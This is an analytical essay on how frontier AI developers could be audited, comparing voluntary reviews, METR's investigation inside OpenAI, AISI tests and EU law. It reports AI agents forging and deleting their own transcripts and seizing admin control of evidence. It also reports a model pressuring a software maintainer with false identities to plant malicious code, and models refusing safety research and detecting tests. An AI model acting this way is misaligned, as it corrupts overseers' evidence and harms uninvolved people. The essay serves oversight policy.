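The trial is a strong argument against letting AI developers choose and pay their auditors without further safeguards, as Illinois will largely do. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on the design of AI audits, recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay the auditor. A levy on frontier developers could finance such a fund. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) agrees that public appointment reduces conflicts of interest, but warns that it may cause delays and that private auditors may get less access to evidence than officials would.

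Re-measurement is much harder to copy in audits of AI developers. In Gujarat, the auditor and the engineer used the same equipment on the same chimney, and the law set a numerical limit to compare with the result. At an AI developer, a second team could repeat parts of a compliance audit, such as checking again who had access to a model's weights on a given day or rerunning a test on the same version of the model. But if two teams disagree about whether the safeguards would stop a skilled attacker, neither team's judgment can be treated as the correct measurement.

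This also limits the use of accuracy bonuses. An auditor could earn a bonus for correctly reporting that a test never took place, because a second team can confirm the report. But paying auditors when their judgement of catastrophic risk matches a second team's would encourage both teams to guess the conventional answer. It would also be hard to tell from experience who was right, because a developer with poor safeguards may go for years without a disaster.

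Random assignment would do less to keep auditors independent if there were few developers and audit firms. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms. If five frontier developers shared three qualified audit firms, a random draw would still stop a developer from dismissing a critical auditor, but each developer could expect to meet every firm within a few years. It could offer all three of them consulting work, or jobs for their staff. Brundage and colleagues recommend bans on other services and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and these rules would matter more than in Gujarat. They also note that many AI experts own shares in frontier developers. Excluding all of these experts from the draw might leave too few qualified people, but including them would defeat the draw's purpose of keeping auditors independent.

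Yearly reassignment would also waste effort, because an auditor might need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex settings for this reason. A three-year term, as in Italy, with no immediate renewal would be a reasonable compromise.

Audits of AI developers mostly cannot be anonymous. A developer would recognize its auditors, and people in the industry would recognize the developer from a report on its newest model even if its name were removed. The Gujarat trial did not need anonymity because it relied on auditors not knowing which of their readings someone would check. An AI regulator could create the same uncertainty by waiting until an auditor has filed its report and then choosing at random which findings a second team will re-examine. The developer would have to preserve the relevant records and model versions until then.

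With so few developers, a regulator would also struggle to spot dishonest auditors from their results. The cluster just below the legal limit was visible in Gujarat because there were hundreds of readings. If five AI developers all narrowly passed, the results might be false, or the developers might have stopped improving their safeguards once they met the standard. Nobody could repeat the Gujarat experiment on so few developers and expect a clear answer.

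Duflo and colleagues mention another way to test a monitor, which the economist David Rahman worked out in theory in 2012. Whoever employs the monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could arrange with one or two people at a developer to remove a required approval from a copy of the release records, then see whether the auditor notices. The test would be inexpensive and would not endanger the public. It would show whether auditors read the files carefully, but would reveal much less about whether they can recognize an inadequate safeguard.

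## Outside reviews that developers accept voluntarily

Unlike the factory owners in Gujarat, frontier developers have mostly been free to choose whether to let auditors in, and nearly everything outsiders have learned about their internal safety work comes from reviews they agreed to. Brundage and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for deeper reviews, in which outsiders would see far more than developers have usually shown them.

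### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues say that verifying a developer's claims and evaluating its practices both require "deep, secure access to non-public information", so a test of the public product doesn't count as an audit, however skilful. They think an audit should cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. This scope is much broader than that of the US laws, which focus on catastrophic risk.

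Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because an accurate finding about one model can be misleading. An auditor who tested only OpenAI's public models in July 2026 would have missed the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Findings also go out of date quickly, for example when a developer loosens a filter or connects a model to a new tool. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let a certificate lapse when the conditions it was based on change.

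No audit can check everything, so they want each report to state how much confidence it deserves, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | Time and access | What it can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in written policies | Differences between policy and practice; undisclosed models; concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
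| 2. Moderate | Months; a partial view of the models' inner workings, safety documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; a sustained cover-up | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years; full access to models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
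| 4. Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that auditors could already work at the first level and might be ready for the second by the middle of the year. They thought the third and fourth would be possible in 2027 at the earliest, and only if serious investment began soon. They recommended the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They stressed that the costs were very uncertain, but even several million dollars is little for a company with revenue in the billions.

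The step from the first level to the second matters most at present. At the first level, the auditor relies largely on the developer's own account of what happened inside the company. At the second, the auditor does roughly what a compliance audit requires, which is to repeat a sample of the developer's own tests, read the records of release decisions and ask staff in several departments how they made those decisions.

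To keep auditors independent, they propose that an auditor's fee not depend on the result. They want progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors that bypass the developer, and they would require such payment at the third level. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the developer. A specialist who owns shares could still work under another lead after disclosing them, and someone who recently left the developer could do a narrow technical task.

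Rules in other industries often treat a client as a threat to an audit firm's independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of the firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI auditors will need a higher limit because they have so few possible clients. A higher limit is realistic, but it relaxes the rule for the auditors who depend most on each client.

### Testing a model before its release

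Most voluntary reviews examine a model rather than the company that made it. In 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR assessed whether the model could cause a catastrophe by greatly speeding up AI research, by copying itself and surviving outside human control, or by sabotaging its developer's work. METR concluded in *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* that all three were unlikely.

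OpenAI let METR use GPT-5, read its written reasoning and see the company's answers to a checklist of questions about the model and its training. METR measured the model's abilities itself, estimating that GPT-5 would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person two hours and 17 minutes. But it could not independently confirm the checklist answers, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication.

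The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has tried to find out whether models would misbehave. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that this is harder than measuring ability, because the tester has to work out what a model will do when it gets the chance. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute gave four frontier models simulated work as coding assistants inside an AI company, to see whether they would sabotage safety research. One was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which the institute received before the model's release.

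The institute found no confirmed sabotage, though two of the models often refused to help with safety research. Those two could also tell a test from real use when asked to, so their good behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks. Neither this review nor METR's could show how the developer's leaders used the results.

### Six days inside OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack went further. The three researchers from METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits, read internal records and spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers. Their seven questions included what the agents did, how they worked together, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

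The three visits show how a review that depends on the developer's consent can work well. On the first visit, from July 29 to 31, the team received about 285 transcripts, which recorded what individual agents did and thought. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they could easily leave out agents that had used the message board for other things. METR pointed out such limitations in its draft reports, and OpenAI invited the team back twice. For the last visit, on August 15 and 16, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, after a simpler search for any agent that had used the main board.

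The team then picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this it estimated that its transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. A financial auditor might check a list of invoices in much the same way, but could insist on a complete list, whereas METR had to ask for one.

Agents had researched how to forge, edit and delete their own transcripts because they wrongly believed that the test's automatic scorer would read them. METR estimated that about 7 percent of the transcripts contained forged entries, though all the forgeries it found were small and easy to spot. By July 19 agents had also gained administrator control over the system that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board's contents until July 20. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could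 not rule it out. An auditor of a frontier developer may therefore have to check whether the company's AI, as well as its staff, has tampered with the evidence.

The amount of evidence was also a problem. The agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because the team relied so heavily on AI to analyse the evidence.

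The AI was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It overlooked a lot of data, invented differences between two sets of transcripts and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case it did not make clear that a change an agent had proposed to Hugging Face's code was malicious. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied.

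In a comment on the discussion forum LessWrong, a reader of METR's report was glad that OpenAI had allowed the investigation but thought the team far too small and the scope far too narrow. The reader asked why nobody from outside was investigating the agents' other break-ins, including those into OpenAI's own systems. This is a fair criticism, though more of the arrangement than of the investigators, who had no right to widen the investigation. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

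### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. According to his account, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

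Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, the three fired researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

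OpenAI's research leaders gave the company's side in an October 9 statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reprints in full. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They also referred to a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but did not explain it. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said that OpenAI had never fired anyone for doing so.

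The public evidence does not settle who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can raise a legitimate concern and also mishandle a document. A developer must be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and it may have legal reasons for keeping the details of a personnel case private. But keeping them private left OpenAI's remaining staff to guess which conversations with an outside reviewer could get them fired.

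The letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. It also asked OpenAI to keep its September promise to place outside auditors inside the company, and not to use the dismissals as a pretext for backing out of it. A research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations, and the October 9 statement added that OpenAI was finalizing contracts with outside assessors. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a blog post sympathetic to the three, thezvi points out that OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it meant it. The text of those contracts, and of any new rules for staff, will be better evidence of whether it did.

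The dispute matters for audits because documents alone would not have been enough for METR, which needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had put the data together. If staff become afraid to talk, a reviewer could learn much less even with the same access to the office and datasets. A contract could protect employees who answer a reviewer's questions, but the company that signs it is also their employer. A statute would give them protection that the company could not withdraw.

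### When the evaluator causes the incident

Outside reviewers can also put strangers at risk. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. In ten runs, models acted against real people and organizations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

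Nobody had told the models to do this, but the institute had made it possible. To measure the models' full ability, it had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters. Some tasks also contained mistakes that made them look impossible to solve by fair means. The institute was not watching the runs live. The behaviour began on July 25, but the institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic only on July 28. They then shut everything down within an hour.

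The model also contributed to the problem. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic later replayed the episode from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of the replays, while three other models did so in between 0 and 13 percent. The institute exists to find such behaviour, but it should do so without exposing a volunteer programmer to an attack.

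Private evaluators have made similar mistakes. In September 2026 Anthropic described four other incidents, all in tests built by one outside partner. The partner told Claude in these tests that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had given it internet access.

AISI has since decided that its staff must justify internet access each time, that monitoring software must be able to block a model during a run, and that someone must check that each task has a legitimate solution. It also plans to have METR review the incident. The three new rules are sensible, and a law requiring audits could impose them on every evaluator. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors from legal action for good-faith work that follows established best practice. Victims of careless tests should still be able to get compensation.

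### Skill and staff

AISI admits in its report that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. AISI is a well-regarded government body with early access to models, so a private firm that visits once a year will find it even harder to keep up.

The Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role they do not understand. Those experts can earn far more by working for a developer. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire specialists, for example in biology or computer security, and take responsibility for the whole report. This is more practical than Chiodo's standard, but the lead auditor must know enough to notice when a specialist has missed something.

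Experts also disagree about audit methods. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary conversations does not reveal new problems before they happen. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, told Axios that companies, researchers and governments urgently need to develop a new science and minimum standards, so that models no longer have an incentive to cheat on tests.

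Better AI tools will make up for some of the shortage. METR thought its investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without them. But OpenAI supplied the model and the credits to run it, and had to remove the model's cybersecurity filters before it was of much use. An auditor who used a rival's model instead would avoid relying on a model that is itself under suspicion, but would be putting one developer's secrets into another's product. A regulator could at least pay for the AI tools and require a second model, or a person, to recheck a random sample of the conclusions.

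Experts with no ties to a developer are scarce. This is probably a bigger obstacle to audits at the first or second level than the total number of auditors, because there are so few frontier developers to audit. Even METR, which will review AISI's incident, depends on good relations with the companies whose models it and AISI both test.

### Britain's position

Britain's AISI is one of the world's best-known testing institutes. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* notes that companies work with AISI voluntarily and that the institute "has no statutory power". British regulators cannot test a model before its release or stop a release they consider too dangerous.

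On September 14, 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which includes members of both houses, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a new independent oversight body (Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026)). It wants the strictest duties to apply to the riskiest systems. It also wants AI developers to bear more responsibility, since British law now applies mostly to companies that use AI.

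The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarizes *Guardrails for Growth*, a report by the House of Commons business committee. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but each company sets its own threshold and judges whether its models meet it. The committee wants a regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent verification of safety claims, pause dangerous training, and delay or prohibit a release. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, and AISI would supply the technical evidence.

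This division of labour makes sense because developers may be more open with an institute that cannot punish them, and elected ministers still decide how much risk is acceptable. But if the regulator could demand whatever AISI had learned, developers would soon treat AISI as part of the regulator. The bill would have to specify which findings AISI must pass on.

The British government has not introduced such a bill. An MP's own bill to ban superintelligent AI is before the Commons, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* says it is unlikely to pass without government support. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham instead proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which Britain will promote when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The agreement would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents,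 independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British law.

The business committee had warned against this sequence, arguing that the search for an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. The committee has the better argument on access. A compact might lead several countries to adopt similar rules, but until Parliament changed the law, AISI would still need a developer's permission to see an unreleased model.

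### Relying on permission

The best argument for voluntary review is its speed. METR and Redwood were inside OpenAI nine days after the company connected the break-in with its own models. They obtained unredacted transcripts and could ask for more as they found gaps. A legislature probably couldn't have listed the right documents in advance, because nobody had foreseen a message board run by 1,200 agents. An official with a general power to demand records might have spent those nine days negotiating with lawyers.

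Trust probably also improved the answers, since researchers who expect a prosecutor to read their answers have reason to say as little as possible. METR's report was unflattering, so a review that a developer invites can still embarrass the developer.

The developers who most need an outside review are the least likely to invite one. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones bear the costs and the public remains exposed to risks from the rest. Companies can log incidents and hand over the serious ones for outside investigation, as METR proposed in July (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). If handing them over is voluntary, the company decides which incidents are serious. OpenAI had known since May that agents were behaving in unexpected ways, but the outside investigation came only after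 a victim had gone public.

Developers can also limit what reviewers publish. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. Under a scheme Dario Amodei proposed in September, evaluators at Anthropic would get about as much access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could still remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that starts by reserving the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety".

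That goes too far, because some details would help attackers. The weakness in Amodei's scheme is that Anthropic would decide what counts as sensitive. METR's freedom to say whether OpenAI's redactions mattered partly addressed this problem. A neutral person with access to both the redacted and unredacted versions would be a better remedy.

Governments can pressure developers to accept audits without passing a general audit law. Brundage and colleagues suggest that public agencies buy frontier AI only from audited companies, especially for defence and health, and that insurers ask for audits before providing cover. A developer could still decline, but it would lose business. This pressure works best on companies that want government contracts or insurance, and does little about models that a company uses only internally.

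A modest law could keep most of the benefits of voluntary review. It could guarantee outside reviewers entry, interviews and a basic set of records, protect employees who speak to them, and let reviewers and developers negotiate any deeper access. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as accountants do when a client withholds its books. Voluntary reviewers can do the same, but the company may not invite them back.

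## The European Union's audits of platforms and powers over AI models

The European Union relies less than Britain on developers' permission, and it has two separate systems. The Digital Services Act (DSA) makes the largest online platforms pay private firms for a yearly audit. The AI Act lets public officials inspect general-purpose AI models. The European Commission, the Union's executive, enforces both laws against the biggest companies.

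### The yearly audit of large platforms

The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, about a tenth of its population. The Commission had designated 28 of them by the end of August 2026, according to *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026). Each must assess every year whether its service creates "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content, harm to children or damage to elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. It must also handle complaints, keep a public archive of advertisements and give researchers access to data. Article 37 requires each company to pay an outside auditor to check its compliance with these duties at least once a year.

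The company chooses its auditor, but the audit firm must not have sold it other services connected with the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the 12 months after it. The firm's fee cannot depend on the result, and it cannot audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. The auditor has a legal right to all relevant data, to the company's premises and to answers to its questions, whereas METR had to ask OpenAI for each of these.

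An auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative, and an auditor who cannot reach one must explain why. Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor recommends improvements, and the company has a month to report how it will carry them out. It may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and says what it will do instead. A negative opinion carries no penalty. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission must build its own case before it can fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or accept binding promises to change.

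### What the auditors reported

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the results for 23 services in the second round of audits. KPMG is one of the firms that carry out these audits. Nineteen services received a negative opinion overall, but failing a single duty is generally enough to produce one. On individual duties, 79 percent of opinions were positive, 15 percent were positive with comments and 6 percent were negative, down from 11 percent negative a year earlier.

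Platforms most often failed the duty to tell people promptly what had happened to content they had reported and how to appeal. Auditors gave 43 percent of services a negative opinion on it. They were much more hesitant about the central duty, assessing systemic risk. Auditors judging whether a service had properly identified its risks gave a positive opinion in 32 percent of cases, approved with comments in 45 percent, gave a negative opinion in only 5 percent, and gave no opinion in 18 percent.

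These counts are rough because auditors used different methods. Wikipedia had no negative opinions in the first round and the highest share of any service in the second. Its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG counted that opinion against every duty in the article, so a few failures could look like many. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors of eight platforms had checked the duty to let users label paid posts, and also found large differences.

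Researchers have mostly been critical of the audits' quality. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, studied the first 19 audit reports and found that auditors had serious difficulty verifying the figures platforms publish about their content moderation. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, read most of the same reports and objects mainly to what the auditors avoided. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would not interpret the law, so EY often used Meta's definitions. For example, the DSA tells platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post plainly illegal content. Facebook defined "frequently" as at least seven violations in a year, and its first penalty was a 24-hour block within a region. An auditor who accepts that definition can check whether Facebook follows its own rule, but not whether the rule satisfies the DSA.

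Holznagel wants auditors to interpret the law themselves, even if they sometimes disagree, as lower courts do. That would be an improvement, but a standard from the regulator works better. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting children online. Most companies now compare their practices with those guidelines, according to Scott and Jahangir's *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026). The pornography site Pornhub argued that checking every visitor's age would endanger adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that argument and found the site non-compliant on child protection for the second year in a row, but Pornhub still refuses to introduce the checks.

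The auditors also avoided the hardest technical subject, the platforms' algorithms. EY's report on YouTube gives no opinion or assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the platform's algorithms, although recommendation algorithms are a main source of the risks the DSA is meant to reduce. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports. An equivalent AI auditor would review a developer's paperwork and decline to say anything about the model.

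### Silence during investigations

Auditors withheld many opinions because the Commission was already investigating the platforms concerned. In the first round of audits, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, including the main ones on systemic risk, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's. In the second round, EY issued no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram. Zalando, an online shop, also had an unusually high share of missing opinions, but its auditors said they had too little evidence.

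The large accounting firms had agreed on this approach through an industry group, the European Contact Group. They argue that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert thinks they also fear being sued if the Commission later contradicts them (*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, 2025). Holznagel finds no basis for the practice in Article 37 and points out that EY said Meta had cooperated fully.

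The accounting firms' argument is weak. Every auditor works with incomplete evidence and can say what it examined and what it concluded. If the firms are worried about liability, the Union could protect opinions given in good faith. At present, an investigation by the regulator means that auditors give no judgement on the duties where there is most reason to suspect a problem.

FTI, which audited X in the first round, ignored the industry guidance. The Commission had opened a case against X in December 2023, but FTI still gave negative opinions on how X assessed and reduced systemic risk, the only negative opinions on those duties in the round. X leaves some borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. FTI criticized X for treating this policy only as a safeguard, without asking whether leaving the posts up was a risk. X also told FTI that it had assessed the risks from its use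 of data, but never produced the assessment.

X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the investigation and the unsettled law. It then hired a different auditor, BDO, which belongs to the industry group. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. KPMG found that BDO gave no negative opinion on any single duty, although BDO's overall opinion was negative because of the number of investigations.

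X may have had other reasons for the change, and the DSA allows it. But after receiving bad findings, X was free to choose a firm whose known policy was to say nothing on the same questions. The factory owners in Gujarat had much the same freedom. Requiring the regulator's consent before a company replaces an auditor who has given a negative opinion would remove the worst of the problem with little added burden.

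### How the Commission used an audit

On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. The decision covered X's misleading blue "verified" badges, its advertising archive and its obstruction of researchers. It did not cover systemic risk, where FTI's criticism had been strongest.

X argued that its auditor had approved the advertising archive. The European Commission replied in *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) that a positive audit does not bind it, and then used the same audit as evidence against X. The auditors had tried and failed to query the archive through its API, the interface that other software uses, and had found the search results "overly challenging for the average user". Because the auditors' evidence was more useful than their verdict, an AI audit law should require auditors to publish or file the tests they ran as well as their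 conclusions.

Even so, the audit played a small part in the case, which rested mainly on the Commission's own trials. These showed, for instance, that X made users wait 200 seconds for reports that its system could deliver in 15. The Commission also used a French research institute's study, in which only 58 percent of a sample of advertisements could be found in the archive. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, observes that researchers without confidential access could in principle have reached the same results. They would not be able to do so in a case about an AI developer's internal tests.

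The Commission can also act without a published audit. In May 2026 it fined the shopping site Temu €200 million because Temu had based its 2024 risk assessment on general information about online retail instead of evidence from its own service (European Commission, *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Temu had not published an audit report by December 2025. The Commission itself judged the assessment inadequate, a kind of judgement most auditors had avoided.

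The Union now has a chance to fix the audits as it evaluates the DSA. On December 4, 2026, the Commission asked the public for evidence on how the law is working, and it aims to finish the evaluation by November 2027 (The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*).

This system is already starting to cover frontier AI. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine because it can answer questions by searching the web. OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the extra duties, and its first yearly audit will follow. The audit will cover matters such as illegal content, children, users' mental health and elections. It could reveal much about how ChatGPT treats distressed teenagers, but not whether OpenAI protects its model weights or stops dangerous internal tests.

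### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The AI Act covers those dangers, but with a different method. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Article 55 gives the provider of such a model four main duties:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
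- report serious incidents
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

The article does not say that an outsider must do the testing. The act's introductory text mentions both internal testing and independent external testing.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts wrote with the Commission's support in 2025, provides for outside evaluators. Companies that sign can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the act, while those that don't must show compliance in another adequate way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

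Under the safety chapter, developers must have independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned and adequate security, and the developer must give them enough access, information and time. The developer must not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission. Once the model is on the market, the developer must also give some outside evaluators free access to its most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards.

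A developer can skip the outside tests if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already undergone the full assessment. This exception is reasonable for small updates, since repeating every test would waste scarce expertise, but the developer makes the comparison itself. Developers can get such judgements wrong even in good faith, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face.

The Code also excuses a developer that looked for evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the omission in its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Without this exception, a shortage of evaluators could block a safe release. But evaluators are likely to be scarcest for unfamiliar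 dangers, which most need an independent test.

Even when neither exception applies, the outside evaluators test a model, usually around its release, and the developer chooses them. The Code does not require a yearly outside audit of whether the developer followed its own safety framework. It leaves that check to the AI Office, which can decide whether to do it.

### The Commission's powers of inspection

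Four articles of the AI Act set out what the Commission can do:

| Article | Power | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and other information | The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, directly or through independent experts | The information received was not enough, or the Commission is investigating systemic risk |
| 93 | Require a provider to comply or add safeguards; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate; extra safeguards require serious concerns arising from an evaluation |
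| 101 | Fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | The breach was deliberate or negligent, and the provider has had a chance to answer |

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to demand information the foundation of the structure, because the AI Office cannot otherwise know what a model can do or how the developer trained it. A developer can be fined for supplying incomplete or misleading information, or for refusing access for an evaluation.

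*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, sets out how far that access can go. The European Commission may ask for a model's weights and source code, access to the machines that run it, and any level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can require the developer to switch off logging so that the company cannot monitor the evaluation. This access is closer to the third of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels than to the limited access most voluntary evaluators receive, though it lasts only as long as the evaluation.

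The rules on outside experts are also stronger than in the DSA. The Commission appoints the experts, so the developer cannot choose a lenient one. Experts must declare their interests, and the Commission must consider any contracts they had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, though these do not automatically disqualify them. The developer may object that an expert lacks independence but cannot choose a replacement.

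Developers get most of the procedural protections that the moral arguments for audits require. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply and let the provider's outside lawyers and experts examine the evidence. The Union's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine. European case law on companies' right to silence, such as the *Orkem* ruling, should also limit the questions officials can ask.

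In an emergency, the Commission may keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, provided the model threatens serious damage and a breach appears likely at first sight. This is a severe step to take on preliminary evidence, since a mistaken order could cost a developer a lot in lost sales. But waiting for a full hearing would make little sense if the model were helping people build a weapon. Whether developers find the power fair will depend largely on how quickly a court can review an order.

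### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that became law in July, did not delay them. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The original act gives providers until August 2027 to comply for models already on sale before August 2025.

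The AI Office sent its first formal demands for information on August 29, less than a month after it gained the power to do so (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Some went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. The Commission did not name the recipients. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data. The answers about external evaluations should show how often developers have relied on the Code's exceptions, but outsiders will learn this only if the Commission chooses to publish it.

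Staffing may limit how much the AI Office can do next. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A panel of 60 independent scientists supports the office. A unit of that size can study a few models closely but could hardly audit every frontier developer each year, even if the law required it. METR's team could not read all the evidence from a single incident, the attack on Hugging Face.

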